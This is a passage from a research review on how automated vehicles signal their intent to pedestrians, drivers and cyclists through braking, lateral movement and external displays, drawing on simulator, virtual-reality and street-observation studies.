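In a second experiment, 40 people in a room-sized projection simulator walked across a virtual street between two cars. In half the trials, the second car braked from 38.5 m away and stopped 2.5 m short of them. The researchers kept the model's values from the first experiment, except for one adjustment for people who set off just before the first car had passed and a new term for trials in which the second car also flashed its headlights. For yielding cars that didn't flash, the model's average crossing times were off by 0.44 seconds, about the same as in the first experiment. That error is small compared with a stop that takes several seconds,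 but it is nearly a third of the 1.4 seconds in the braking example.

*Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 publications that apply accumulation models to traffic, six of them about pedestrians crossing. The models often described the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or threshold did, but they didn't consistently beat other kinds of model. In a 2025 comparison by Tian and colleagues, the accumulation model was reused without refitting and matched the data in fewer conditions than a simpler model in which people respond once a visual cue passes a threshold. Most of the publications that estimated parameters pooled their participants, so differences between bold and timid pedestrians show up as noise. Of the 28 publications, 23 share at least one author with the review, so an outside check would be useful.

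Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of mental load is best described as a weaker response to the evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this. Goyal and colleagues' inattention parameter for hallway robots works in a similar way. Markkula and colleagues (2023) built a model in which each road user also estimates what the other is likely to do. Only the versions that combined this probabilistic inference with evidence accumulation reproduced the early and late peaks in crossing times. This lends some support to applying observer models to traffic, although the peaks are only one pattern and Pekkanen and colleagues' simpler model also reproduces them.

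*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* offers a rival account of the same effects of speed and stopping distance, in which pedestrians choose as well as they can with noisy eyesight. Which account is right may not matter much to a designer, as long as both predict that people cross sooner when a car stops farther back.

### Braking early in experiments

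Fuest, Michalowski and colleagues (2018), in *Using the Driving Behavior of an Automated Vehicle to Communicate Intentions*, ran a Wizard-of-Oz study with real vehicles in a shared space, where cars and pedestrians use the same surface. They measured how long 30 pedestrians took to recognise what a supposedly automated vehicle and an ordinary one were going to do. The pedestrians could tell the vehicle's intent from the way it drove, and they were no faster when they could see a driver. A sample of 30 is too small to rule out a small effect of seeing the driver, but the result suggests that motion was enough for people to work out the intent in that setting.

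*How Should an Automated Vehicle Communicate Its Intention to a Pedestrian?*, a virtual-reality study from the Technical University of Munich, asked people to press a button once they understood what an approaching automated car was going to do, and to rate how it drove. It concluded that a car that is going to slow for pedestrians should do so early. The button presses are evidence of when people understood the car's intention, not of when they would have crossed. A person may press the button two seconds before she is willing to step onto the road, in which case the early braking hasn't saved any time. She may still prefer to know early, but researchers would have to measure that separately from crossing time.

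*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) checks its simulated pedestrians against data in which people set off earlier when the car braked sooner and stopped farther from the crossing. The simulated pedestrians did the same. But braking point and stopping distance changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. An experiment that separated them would be worth running, because stopping 4 m short is much easier than braking 20 m early.

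### Moving sideways and dipping the nose

A car can also signal its intent by moving sideways within its lane. *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* tested offsets of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 m in online videos. *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly* (2021) followed this up with 1,104 online participants, who held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The signal worked better when the car moved towards the pedestrian to show that it would yield and away to show that it would keep going than when the meanings were reversed.

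This makes sense if people read a move away as a driver giving them room while passing. But a pedestrian could also reasonably see a car steering towards her as a threat. The study shows which of two codes works better, but not whether a pedestrian who met such a car once would realise that its position was a signal. On a narrow street, the car might not have 0.8 m to spare.

Braking makes a car's nose dip, and an active suspension can exaggerate the dip or produce it before the car has slowed much. This would avoid the main drawback of early braking, since the car could signal without losing speed. A 2023 dissertation at the University of Freiburg, *Evaluation of communication between automated vehicles and pedestrians*, tested the idea. In virtual reality, people decided to cross sooner when the car used an active pitch motion than when it gave no added signal, and a combination of pitch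 and an external display worked best. In a later Wizard-of-Oz experiment with a real vehicle, three different pitch motions had no effect on how people crossed, but a display and a sound helped.

The real vehicle is the better guide because the signal has to work on a road. The dip may be too small to see. If a car's body tilts by 1 degree about its middle, a bumper 2 m in front of that point drops by 3.5 cm, which would be easy to miss from 30 m away. The dissertation also reports that crossing behaviour varied widely between people, which makes a small effect hard to detect.

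### Drivers and cyclists

In *Communication via motion* (2021), 34 people in a driving simulator met an automated car that signalled who had right of way through its motion. The car varied its speed in several ways, including braking in one step or two, and either stayed in line or moved sideways by a smaller or larger amount. When it moved sideways, participants passed it in less time, crashed less often and rated its communication more highly.

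The same experiment included a failure in which the automated car changed its manoeuvre partway through. Participants could not control the situation that followed, and their trust in automated vehicles fell. The researchers concluded that such changes must not happen. A clear signal makes people act sooner, which puts them in more danger if the car then does something else. The same danger arises when a car brakes early for a pedestrian, then releases the brake because its software has reclassified her as a signpost.

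Cyclists need to know earlier than pedestrians whether a car will yield, because they are already moving. A cyclist at 18 km/h who brakes at 2 m/s² needs about 6 m to stop. If she can tell that a car is yielding only when it has almost stopped, she may have had to brake already, and getting going again takes effort. In an observational study, Zhang and colleagues (in Wintersberger, Löcken and Dey's collection *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users*, 2024) used video and recorded paths to study right-turning motorists and cyclists at a junction with traffic lights. They identified three common patterns of communication but did not test different ways of braking.

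Vehicle size also matters. In the same collection, Fabricius and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of heavy trucks near pedestrians and cyclists, and found that most of the reported cues came from movement. They also noted that truck drivers try to avoid unnecessary braking and accelerating, and that pedestrians and cyclists can feel less safe near trucks. A truck driver who slows only slightly may therefore be yielding, but a pedestrian used to cars may think the truck isn't going to stop.

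### Slowing down for some other reason

Domeyer and colleagues (2020), whom de Winter and Dodou quote, hold that "behavior is the basis for on-road communication". They give behavior priority over lights and other explicit signals, but said that research on those signals was still needed. Their claim is hard to dispute in one respect, since pedestrians will read a car's speed and position whether or not it has a display. A display that contradicts these cues can do harm, though the cues themselves can still leave a pedestrian unsure.

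A car may slow down for reasons unrelated to the pedestrian, such as a junction beyond the crossing, another person or a faulty sensor. Suppose two cars are each 60 m from a crossing and travelling at about 50 km/h. The first brakes at 1.6 m/s² and will stop at the crossing, while the second brakes at 1 m/s² for a bend and will go over the crossing at 31 km/h. After one second, the first is doing 44 km/h and the second 46 km/h. After three seconds they are doing 33 and 39 km/h, and the difference is still not obvious to somebody who sees only one of them.

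Suppose half of all cars yield at a crossing and every one of them starts braking 60 m away, but a fifth of the others also slow there for other reasons. A pedestrian who sees a car start to brake at that distance can be 83% sure that it will yield, which is not enough to step in front of it. If only one in 50 of the others is still slowing that hard at 20 m, she can be 98% sure by then. Earlier braking gives her a signal sooner, but the signal is less reliable because more of the cars that won't yield also slow at that distance.

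Gentle early braking also keeps the car moving slowly for longer before it stops. The car that brakes from 60 m spends 3.5 seconds below 20 km/h, compared with 2.3 seconds for the one that brakes from 40 m. The car that brakes hard and then rolls spends about 6 seconds below that speed. People have seen drivers do this when they can't decide whether to go, so a pedestrian may wave the car on or wait to see what it does.

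A pedestrian who misreads a car can sometimes correct the mistake. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, simulated pedestrians sometimes ran or turned back after stepping into the road, and they abandoned crossings more often in heavier traffic, as real pedestrians did in earlier research. Models that end when the evidence reaches a threshold do not represent these corrections. A child or a person on crutches is less likely to get back to the kerb, so a car that stops well short is safer for them than one that only starts braking early.

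## Experiments: external displays on automated vehicles

A car that brakes early to make its intent clear usually arrives later. A lamp or screen could signal the same intent before the car slows, without adding travel time. But the display isn't physically linked to the brakes, so a car doing 50 km/h can show a yielding signal and drive straight on. Slowing to 15 km/h, by contrast, makes the car less dangerous even if its software then changes the plan.

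### Messages, forms and addressees

Designers had proposed dozens of displays by mid-2019. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) collected 70 concepts from research papers, patents, industry showcases and informal designs, and coded each along 18 dimensions. Some never became working prototypes, so the counts describe proposed designs rather than displays in use on the road.

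The main difference between displays is what a pedestrian can learn from them:

| Message | Example | Concepts, out of 70 | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is on | A steady lamp | 16 | Whether the car will yield |
| The car has detected someone | A light that follows her as she walks | 4 with this message alone, 11 that add it to the car's intent | Whether the car will yield to her |
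| The car is yielding | A pulsing light band | 45 | Whether it is yielding to her or to someone else |
| She may cross | The word WALK | 20 | Whether the other traffic will stop |

The counts overlap because many concepts have more than one message.

A message that a car has detected a pedestrian addresses the worry that its sensors have missed her, though it doesn't indicate what the car will do. In a virtual-reality experiment by Epke and colleagues (2021), which de Winter and Dodou describe, people gestured at a car to show they wanted to cross, and stopped gesturing sooner when it displayed "I SEE YOU". Displays could also give information about other traffic. Ter Borg and colleagues (2019) proposed that a parked car could warn a pedestrian about an approaching vehicle she can't see.

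Nearly all the concepts (68) used visual signals. Abstract lights were the most common, appearing in 48 concepts, followed by symbols in 20, words in 16, and eyes, smiles or other human features in 10. Twelve concepts projected signals onto the road. Only 20 used sound, and the 48 that relied on sight alone would convey nothing to a blind pedestrian.

Pedestrians were among the intended readers of 64 concepts, cyclists of 16 and drivers of ordinary vehicles of 10. Designers put 56 of the concepts on passenger cars and only three on trucks or full-size buses.

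### Whether she is the one being addressed

Most displays show the same message to everybody in sight. Dey and colleagues found 47 concepts that did only this, and just nine that made it clear to a particular person whether it was safe to go. If two people stand at the same corner and only one has priority over the car, a light signalling that the car will yield is right for one and wrong for the other, and neither can tell whom it is for.

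Displays that indicate more precisely whom they are addressing can usually serve fewer people. Artificial eyes can look at only one pedestrian at a time, while any number of people can see a light band. A projector can project a crossing onto the road directly in front of the person the car is yielding to, which makes it obvious whom the car is addressing, but someone standing beside her may still follow her into the road.

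Some researchers propose sending a personal message to the pedestrian's phone or augmented-reality glasses instead. Recipients would know the message was meant for them, but people without the device would not get it. Pedestrians who never chose to deal with the car would also have to buy equipment to understand it.

### Instructions, words and colours

Researchers disagree about whether a display should tell people what to do. Human-factors experts interviewed by Tabone and colleagues, and the 2018 ISO document, advise against instructions such as WALK because an ordinary car may be arriving in the next lane or the wrong person may read the message. De Winter and Dodou also present the opposing argument that instructions are unambiguous and pedestrian traffic lights already use them.

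The comparison with traffic lights is imperfect because a traffic light that shows pedestrians a walk signal also shows red to the traffic that would hit them, while a car can stop only itself. A car that displays WALK on its windscreen therefore can't guarantee that it is safe to cross a road with more than one lane.

The problem remains even when a display gives no instructions, because a pedestrian may take a statement for an instruction. She may read a light that means "this car is yielding" as an invitation to cross. In experiments, the word GO, arrows and red lamps have all confused participants, who couldn't tell whether the signal described the car's next move or their own. Other participants have mistaken light displays for sensors.

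People who know the language understand written words without training, and in the four-legged robot experiment described earlier, people predicted the robot's movements better from written phrases than from lights. But reading takes focused attention, and small children can't do it. Words also get harder to read with distance. At 50 m, a letter 15 cm tall is only about twice the height of the smallest letter that someone with normal eyesight can make out.

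People have to learn what an abstract light means. De Clercq, Ackermann and Hensch, each with colleagues, reported in 2019 that some messages weren't intuitive. Other experiments suggest that people get used to a new display after a few encounters. De Winter and Dodou question whether pedestrians would still apply this learning under stress, when they might fall back on whatever the light seems to mean.

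Cyan is a popular choice for lights because it has no established meaning in traffic, unlike red and green. Lamp regulations reserve many of the other colours for different purposes. But some shades of cyan are easy to confuse with green. Of the 59 concepts whose colours Dey and colleagues could identify, 37% used white, 30% green and 29% cyan or turquoise.

Red and green are also ambiguous in the same way as GO. Green on the front of a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Cyan avoids this ambiguity only because it has no meaning to pedestrians until someone explains it.

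### Holding a button while it feels safe

The usual experiment puts one pedestrian in front of one car. De Winter and Dodou describe one by De Clercq and colleagues (2019) in which participants watched approaching cars in virtual reality and held down a button for as long as they felt safe to cross. The cars had a front brake light, a smile, the word WALK, a moving light strip or no display.

Cars that yielded started braking 35 m from the participant and stopped 7.5 m away. The display changed to its yielding message when the car was 50 m away (before braking), 35 m away (as braking began) or 20 m away (after braking began).

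Compared with no display, every display increased the share of participants who felt safe when the car was going to stop and reduced that share when it was not going to stop. The displays helped most when the message changed at 50 m, because participants couldn't yet tell from the car's movement whether it would stop.

If the car was travelling at 50 km/h, it would cover the 15 m between the message and the start of braking in 1.1 seconds, so pedestrians would know its intent that much sooner and the car would lose no time. At 20 m away, it would already have slowed to about 34 km/h, so a display that changed only then would add less to what pedestrians could already see.

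Before an automated car starts slowing down, its software has already planned the stop, and an external display can make that plan visible. De Winter and Dodou call this "superhuman performance". A human driver has few ways to do the same, since brake lights face backwards and come on only when she brakes.

The experiment shows that people understood and believed the displays, but they only pressed a button and might act differently when stepping into the road. The 50 m result also suggests that a wrong message would be most likely to mislead pedestrians when a display helps them most, because they can't check it against the car's movement.

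### When the light is wrong

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested how pedestrians respond when a car's external display gives the wrong message. Participants crossed a virtual road in front of automated cars with a light strip that came on when a car was going to stop. At the 19th encounter, the strip came on but the car kept its speed. According to de Winter and Dodou, many participants stepped onto the road, and some walked into the path of the virtual car.

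Over-reliance means trusting a signal more than its reliability justifies. A pedestrian who over-relies on a display no longer checks whether the car is slowing. This becomes more likely with repeated good experience, as people learn what the light means and get used to crossing without that check.

A pedestrian can't learn from experience how reliable a display is. If she has seen one give the right message 18 times in a row, its failure rate could still be as high as 15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. She would need to see about 3,000 correct messages in a row to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, and she would probably stop checking long before then.

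The participants knew that a virtual car couldn't hurt them, so more of them may have stepped out than would on a real street. But someone who crossed in front of such cars every day for a year would have far more practice at trusting the light than the participants had.

Kaleefathullah and colleagues describe how the failure could happen in real traffic. A car fails to detect a pedestrian but is going to stop for someone else further along. Its display is accurate, but the pedestrian thinks the message is for her and steps out too early. Better lamps and more reliable display software wouldn't prevent this, because the display is working as designed.

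A designer could reduce the risk by letting the yielding light come on only when the car is already braking, so that it never signals a stop while the car is still at full speed. But this would rule out turning the light on at 50 m, the condition in which De Clercq and colleagues found the largest gain. A detection light that points at a particular person might help a pedestrian the car has missed, provided she notices that it isn't pointing at her.

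Motion can mislead people too, as the simulator experiment with drivers showed when the automated car changed its manoeuvre partway through. But even when a car's braking gives a false impression, it slows the car and so makes it better able to stop.

### Displays in two lanes at once

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when more than one car has a display. They had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual four-lane street while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Automated cars came along the two nearest lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars yielded in only one of these lanes.

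The cars in each lane had either no display, a statement about the car ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). All the messages were the same colour. The two lanes together made nine combinations, and participants saw each one twice, once with the near lane yielding and once with the far lane yielding.

| Near lane | Far lane | Average wait before crossing |
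|---|---|---|
| No display | No display | 11.7 s |
| Statement | No display | 8.9 s |
| Instruction | No display | 7.6 s |
| No display | Statement | 9.5 s |
| No display | Instruction | 9.1 s |
| Instruction | Statement | 13.4 s |
| Instruction | Instruction | 13.6 s |
| Statement | Instruction | 14.2 s |
| Statement | Statement | 15.0 s |

Displays on cars in only one lane shortened the wait, as the experiments with a single car would suggest. But when cars in both lanes had displays, people waited longer than with none. A manufacturer that tests its display on an otherwise empty road would therefore find a benefit that could disappear once competitors fit displays too.

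Ye and colleagues attribute the longer waits to the mental effort of reading several displays, but participants may also have waited out of caution. Because the lanes always behaved differently, two working displays always showed conflicting messages, and it is sensible to wait when one car's screen reads "Walk" and the other's reads "Stop". The experiment doesn't show what would happen if both lanes yielded.

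The gaze data help show whether a display draws attention away from other traffic. With no displays, participants spent 17% of their car-viewing time looking at cars in the far lane. This rose to 34% when only far-lane cars displayed statements and 27% when only far-lane cars displayed instructions. Ye and colleagues call this distraction, but a pedestrian has to cross the far lane too, so looking there in advance could be useful.

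The effect on attention to the near lane is more worrying, because the near car would reach people first. In Ye and colleagues' statistical model, displays in the far lane alone cut the time that people spent looking at the near car by an estimated 40 to 45%, roughly. Their wait fell by only about a fifth, so the shorter wait doesn't account for all of the drop.

Some participants also crossed as though a yielding car in the far lane made both lanes safe. Ye and colleagues counted a person as misled if she looked at the non-yielding car and waited for it much less than in trials where the other lane had no displays. Yielding cars in the far lane caused most of these errors, and instructions caused more than statements did.

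This measures carelessness rather than collisions, and a quick glance is sometimes enough, but it supports the experts' objection to instructions. A manufacturer might still ignore the experts, because participants crossed sooner with instructions and rated them as more useful and satisfying.

### Pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Cars can't easily carry a separate display for each kind of road user, so *eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one display would work for three kinds. Its virtual car had a cyan light band on all four sides that pulsed slowly when the car was yielding.

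The 40 participants, who were 25 years old on average, each took all three roles. As pedestrians, they crossed a two-lane road. As drivers, they turned left at a junction where every vehicle had to give way to another, so nobody had clear priority. As cyclists, they rode straight on while automated cars turned right across their path. Each participant completed 18 trials, doing each task with and without the light band in three situations: with nobody else nearby, with people standing around, and with somebody crossing their path.

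| Measure | No display | Light band |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to 3) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 3.72 |
| Understanding of the car (1 to 5) | 3.11 | 3.93 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.24 | 7.81 |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.05 s | 13.79 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.84 s | 20.24 s |

All these differences were statistically significant. Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can serve all three groups, because the display's effect on people's ratings depended on their role only for usability.

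The behavioural results support that conclusion less strongly. With the light band, drivers started moving 1.3 seconds sooner, but cyclists started 1.4 seconds later, and there was no significant difference in how soon pedestrians stepped out. Cyclists also spent a larger share of their time looking at the automated cars when the cars had the light band. Perhaps they were waiting for a signal they would not otherwise have needed, though the bicycle simulator's slow brakes may have made them cautious anyway.

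The timing of the light may explain the result for pedestrians. Colley and colleagues say in one place that it blinks when the car intends to yield and in another that it blinks when the car has fully stopped. Participants complained that it came late. A light that comes on as the car stops only confirms what pedestrians can already see. Colley and colleagues recommend a signal three to five seconds before the car arrives.

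The ratings probably overstate the benefit. Colley and colleagues wanted to test whether people would understand the light without an explanation, but before each trial with the display, participants read that the strip would blink when the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before the other trials, they read that the cars would not communicate through a display. The light came on only when an automated car was going to yield, so the trials can't show how people would react to a false signal or to one meaning that the car would drive on.

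With the display, pedestrians felt safer and found the task less demanding, but they crossed no sooner. This result bears on whether being understandable is worth something in itself. The display did nothing for pedestrians if only travel time counts, but anyone who thinks people near a machine shouldn't have to worry about what it will do would see a real benefit, as long as the feeling of safety is justified. In this experiment it was justified for the automated car, which the researchers had programmed to stop when it signalled, but not for the human-driven cars in the far lane, which did not stop.

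### A display that stays off when nobody is confused

If displays compete for attention, a car could show one only when a pedestrian needs it. *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software built to detect when a pedestrian's expectation of who will go first conflicts with the car's plan.

The software considers how much each party would have to speed up or slow down to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the other. For a pedestrian who is $d$ metres from that point and walking at speed $v$, with a car due there in $T$ seconds, the required acceleration is

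$$a = \frac{2(d - vT)}{T^2}$$

Suppose she is 3 m away and walking at 1 m/s. If the car is 2 seconds away, $a$ is 0.5 m/s². She would have to speed up to arrive when the car does, so she will probably let it go first. If the car is 5 seconds away, $a$ is −0.16 m/s². She would have to slow down to arrive when it does, so she will probably cross ahead of it.

Sun and colleagues used the two parts of this fraction to train a classifier on 275 encounters from drone recordings of real junctions. It was right about who would go first in roughly 95% of cases. The software then gives the car and the pedestrian scores between 0 and 1, $s_c$ and $s_p$, for how strongly each seems inclined to go first, and combines them:

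$$\text{agreement} = s_c(1 - s_p) + s_p(1 - s_c)$$

The display comes on when the agreement is below 0.9. If the car scores 0.05 and the pedestrian 0.95, the agreement is about 0.91 and the display stays off. If both score 0.2, each is waiting for the other. The agreement is 0.32, so the display comes on.

In virtual reality, 32 people crossed a two-lane road with an automated car in one lane and a human-driven car coming the other way. The automated car had no display, an ordinary display that came on when it was 25 m away, or the new display. It moved the same way in all three conditions. The car's message was WALK when it was going to yield and DON'T WALK when it wasn't.

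| Measure | No display | Comes on at 25 m | Comes on when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields: first look to start of crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Car yields: time spent looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Car yields: perceived safety (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Car yields: reported attention to surroundings (0 to 10) | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Car drives on: first look to stopping | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s |

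The yielding car started braking 15 m away at 7 m/s and stopped 2.5 m short, about 6 seconds after it set off. When participants looked at the car straight away, they typically started crossing about a second after it had stopped if it had no display. With the new display, they started about a second before it stopped, when it was 4 m away and still moving at 8 or 9 km/h.

The new display's advantage over the ordinary one is less certain. People started crossing 0.65 seconds sooner with the new display, but their times varied so much that an independent-samples test on the published averages gives a t-value of only about 1.2, which isn't significant. The new display also came on in every trial in which the car yielded, so any advantage in those trials must have come from its timing. When the car drove on, the display came on in only 17 of 32 trials, which is better evidence that a car can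 sometimes do without a message.

The human-driven car provides another test of whether a display hides traffic. For trials in which the automated car was not yielding, Sun and colleagues measured the gap between the times at which the pedestrian and the human-driven car would reach the point where their paths crossed. With no display, half of these gaps were between 2 and 5 seconds. With the ordinary display, half were between 1.4 and 3.8 seconds, and with the new one, between 1.7 and 4.5. So people left smaller margins in front of the human-driven car, which had no display, when the automated car had one, and the new design only partly corrected this.

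A display that is usually off is also ambiguous. It may be dark because the software has determined that the pedestrian and the car agree, or because the sensors haven't detected her. She can't tell which, and she needs a warning most when she hasn't been detected.

### Does a car need a display at all?

De Winter and Dodou set out three arguments against displays and five in favour. Several of them answer each other directly.

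Opponents of external displays say that pedestrians can already learn what they need from a car's movement, so a display isn't needed to replace the driver. De Winter and Dodou reply that people do look at drivers. In their study in a parking garage, 36 people wearing eye trackers often glanced at the driver, presumably to predict what the car would do. Garages are unusual, however, because cars there move slowly and start from a standstill, which gives people time and a reason to look inside.

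Supporters of external displays also reply that people misread movement. In the large online study of sideways movement, few participants understood the movement as a signal, and many thought that the car was avoiding them or that something had gone wrong. When an automated car crept forward, people couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or intentional. Unfamiliar movements may therefore need standards and training as much as lamps do. This is a fair objection to signalling with special manoeuvres, but it applies less to ordinary braking, which people see every day.

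The European crash figures described earlier only partly support the case for external displays. Some of the people hit had wrongly assumed that the driver had seen them. A display that turns on when the vehicle detects someone could have corrected that assumption, but only if they had noticed that the display was off.

The argument from superhuman performance is that a display may be worth having if it can reveal a plan no driver could have shown, even if pedestrians lose nothing when there is no driver. De Clercq and colleagues provide good evidence for this with one car on an empty road, but the two-lane results give reason to doubt that it extends much further.

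Another objection is that designers disagree on what a display should look like. De Winter and Dodou answer that displays serve several purposes, such as announcing a stop, showing that automation is on, or showing that the car has detected someone. This explains why messages differ, but not why designers use half a dozen colours for the same message. A regulator could mandate one colour, but it would be harder to decide which of several cars may signal a pedestrian to walk, because none of them controls the others.

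Opponents also say that displays distract and confuse people and lead them to trust the cars too much. People's preference for displays does little to answer these safety concerns. In the experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, 23 of 28 participants ranked having no display last of the five options, but participants in the two-lane experiment gave better ratings to the instructions that misled them more often. Practice reduces confusion but probably increases over-reliance. Distraction may matter less outdoors than in a headset, if only because pedestrians in ordinary traffic often don't notice the display.

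De Clercq's and Sun's teams kept the car's motion the same with and without a display, which isolates the effect of the display. The most useful comparison, which these experiments lack, would be between a car with a display and a car without one that moves in a way that makes it clearer the car is yielding. Sun's car stopped only 2.5 m from the pedestrian. By the calculation in the previous section, stopping a few metres farther back would let people recognise a yielding car sooner and would delay the car very little. If this worked as well as showing WALK on the windscreen, it would also have the advantage of implying nothing about whether the next lane is safe.

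## Street observation: pedestrians, drivers and automated cars

Participants in display experiments know they are there to watch a car, whereas street observation can record what people do without being asked to watch anything. If pedestrians and drivers rarely signal to each other in ordinary traffic, removing the driver takes away little communication for a display to replace.

### Signals at ordinary crossings

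In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic* (2021), Lee, Madigan and colleagues observed people crossing at six places without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich. Drivers had priority everywhere except at a zebra crossing in Munich. The speed limit was 50 km/h, apart from one 30 km/h road at the Munich junction.

The observers worked in pairs. One watched a pedestrian from a point 2 to 5 m before the kerb until the pedestrian reached the other side, while the other watched the driver of the approaching vehicle. They described what they saw into a voice recorder, then filled in an app that listed 99 possible events, which the researchers later merged into 20 categories. Of 989 observations, the researchers kept the 701 in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time.

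| Site | Interactions | Pedestrian gestured | Driver gestured | Vehicle slowed for her | Vehicle passed her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 200 | 8 of 199 | 3 of 138 | 59 | 152 |
| Athens junction | 211 | 9 of 211 | 5 of 168 | 36 | 82 |
| Munich junction | 107 | 4 of 107 | 5 of 50 | 23 | 54 |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 9 of 87 | 3 of 53 | 10 | 61 |
| Munich road with no crossing | 25 | 0 of 25 | No data | 0 | 23 |
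| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 8 of 71 | 3 of 66 | 52 | 10 |

No driver sounded the horn, and only two flashed their lights. About 4% of drivers and 5% of pedestrians made a hand gesture. By contrast, 89% of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

The lack of signals is partly unsurprising, because the vehicle passed the pedestrian in more than half of the interactions, and someone waiting for a car that has priority doesn't need a signal from its driver. The zebra crossing is a better test because drivers there have to give way, and they still rarely gestured. British drivers also have a reason not to. Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *On face value* that, under the Highway Code, drivers should not wave, flash their lights or use the horn to invite people over a zebra crossing.

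The observers had planned to record eye contact too, but dropped it after a pilot because they couldn't tell for certain whether it had occurred. The study therefore shows that horns, flashing lights and waving are rare, but not how common eye contact is. It also has no record of what the driver's hands did in about a third of the interactions.

In Leeds, Athens and Munich, 144 pedestrians answered questions about the crossing they had just made. Those in Leeds and Athens reported using more information from the vehicle, such as its speed and distance, than from the driver. The difference was not significant in Munich, where only 14 people answered. About half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. But 27% of pedestrians said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross, far more than the share who waved.

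Lee and colleagues add that signals may be more common on slower roads, at short distances and in deadlocks, where each party waits for the other. An automated car may need a way to signal in a deadlock even if it can do without one at an ordinary crossing.

### What eye contact adds

Official safety advice in several places tells pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers, and some evidence supports this. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a field experiment in which pedestrians working for the researchers either stared at approaching drivers or didn't. Drivers stopped more often for those who stared.

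de Winter and Dodou report a study by Uttley and colleagues (2020), who found that pedestrians in a car park looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. When the pedestrian looked, the driver either stopped or drove on. When she didn't, the driver was more likely to slow down without stopping. Uttley and colleagues took the slowing as hesitation and suggested that a look prompts the driver to decide. It could also work the other way, with pedestrians looking up when a car does something definite, but the staring experiment supports their explanation.

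Eye contact may influence the driver as well as inform the pedestrian. A display on an automated car can show the pedestrian what the car is going to do, but it doesn't give her a way to make the car stop. Software could respond to her gaze, but she would have to know that it did.

Signals also change during an encounter. Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions* summarises a study of US traffic by Pipkorn and colleagues (2025), in which drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. Later, only one of them was still giving cues. Pipkorn and colleagues included movement and gaze as well as waving, so their result is compatible with the low counts in the three European cities.

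Movement could give pedestrians enough information in nearly every encounter, even if misread movement causes many of the crashes that do occur. If one encounter in 100,000 ended in a crash because somebody misread a car, an observer who watched 701 encounters would have less than a 1% chance of seeing such a crash. This would be consistent with the European crash sample described earlier, in which most people had seen the vehicle, though only 20 of the 56 people in it were pedestrians and the rest were cyclists.

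### Crossing in front of an empty driver's seat

In 2015, California required a person in the driver's seat of every self-driving test car, so researchers at Stanford disguised the driver as part of the seat. They built a costume from wire mesh and papier-mâché and covered it with an ordinary seat cover, leaving black see-through fabric in front of the driver's face. He wore black gloves and steered from the bottom of the wheel. The car, a Volkswagen e-Golf, had sensors on the outside and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". According to an earlier paper by Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2015), also called *Ghost driver*, the disguise convinced more than 80% of participants in the first trials.

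The 2016 study covered 67 people at two places on the Stanford campus. The first was a car park exit that crossed a pavement where pedestrians had right of way. A coordinator radioed the driver when someone was coming, so that the car arrived just as that person was about to cross. Interviewers then stopped those who had time to talk. The second was a traffic circle, where the researchers only filmed because the cyclists were going too fast to stop safely for questions.

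On the first day, the driver was cautious. On the second, he approached faster and stopped later, then briefly moved forward just as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a car with unreliable pedestrian detection. People who saw no driver still crossed smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing as they were about to step out. The car starting again after it had stopped seems to have troubled them more than the lack of a visible driver.

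In *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Moore and colleagues (2019) used the method in everyday traffic. Their car had no display and communicated only by stopping at a crosswalk. Some pedestrians were surprised by the car and others didn't notice that it seemed driverless, but all of them crossed in front of it. A short companion paper, *Visualizing implicit eHMI for autonomous vehicles* (2019), adds that they crossed with little hesitation.

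This is good evidence that people don't need a driver's permission to walk in front of a car that is stopping at a crosswalk. It is weaker evidence about the moments before, when the car has slowed but might still go, which is when eye contact had an effect in the online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues. A pedestrian who would have stepped out a second earlier if a driver had nodded still counts as having crossed without trouble.

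Other hidden-driver studies found that people do react to the empty seat. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) reports a field study with 130 people in the Netherlands in which pedestrians changed their behaviour in front of such a car. Large and colleagues describe earlier work in which pedestrians felt less safe or were unsure how the encounter would go, and some crossed behind the car. In other studies, people played with the car to test its sensors or were aggressive towards it.

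How people respond to an automated car may depend largely on whether they notice that it is automated. Lee and Domeyer describe a hidden-driver study by Berge and colleagues (2025) in which 30% of cyclists noticed that the car appeared to have no driver, and 98% did when the experimenters prompted them. In another, by Harkin and colleagues (2025), pedestrians and cyclists at a junction with traffic lights started crossing sooner in front of the automated car than in front of an ordinary one, and turned to look at it more often, although only 18.7% recognised it as automated. They didn't report feeling less safe.

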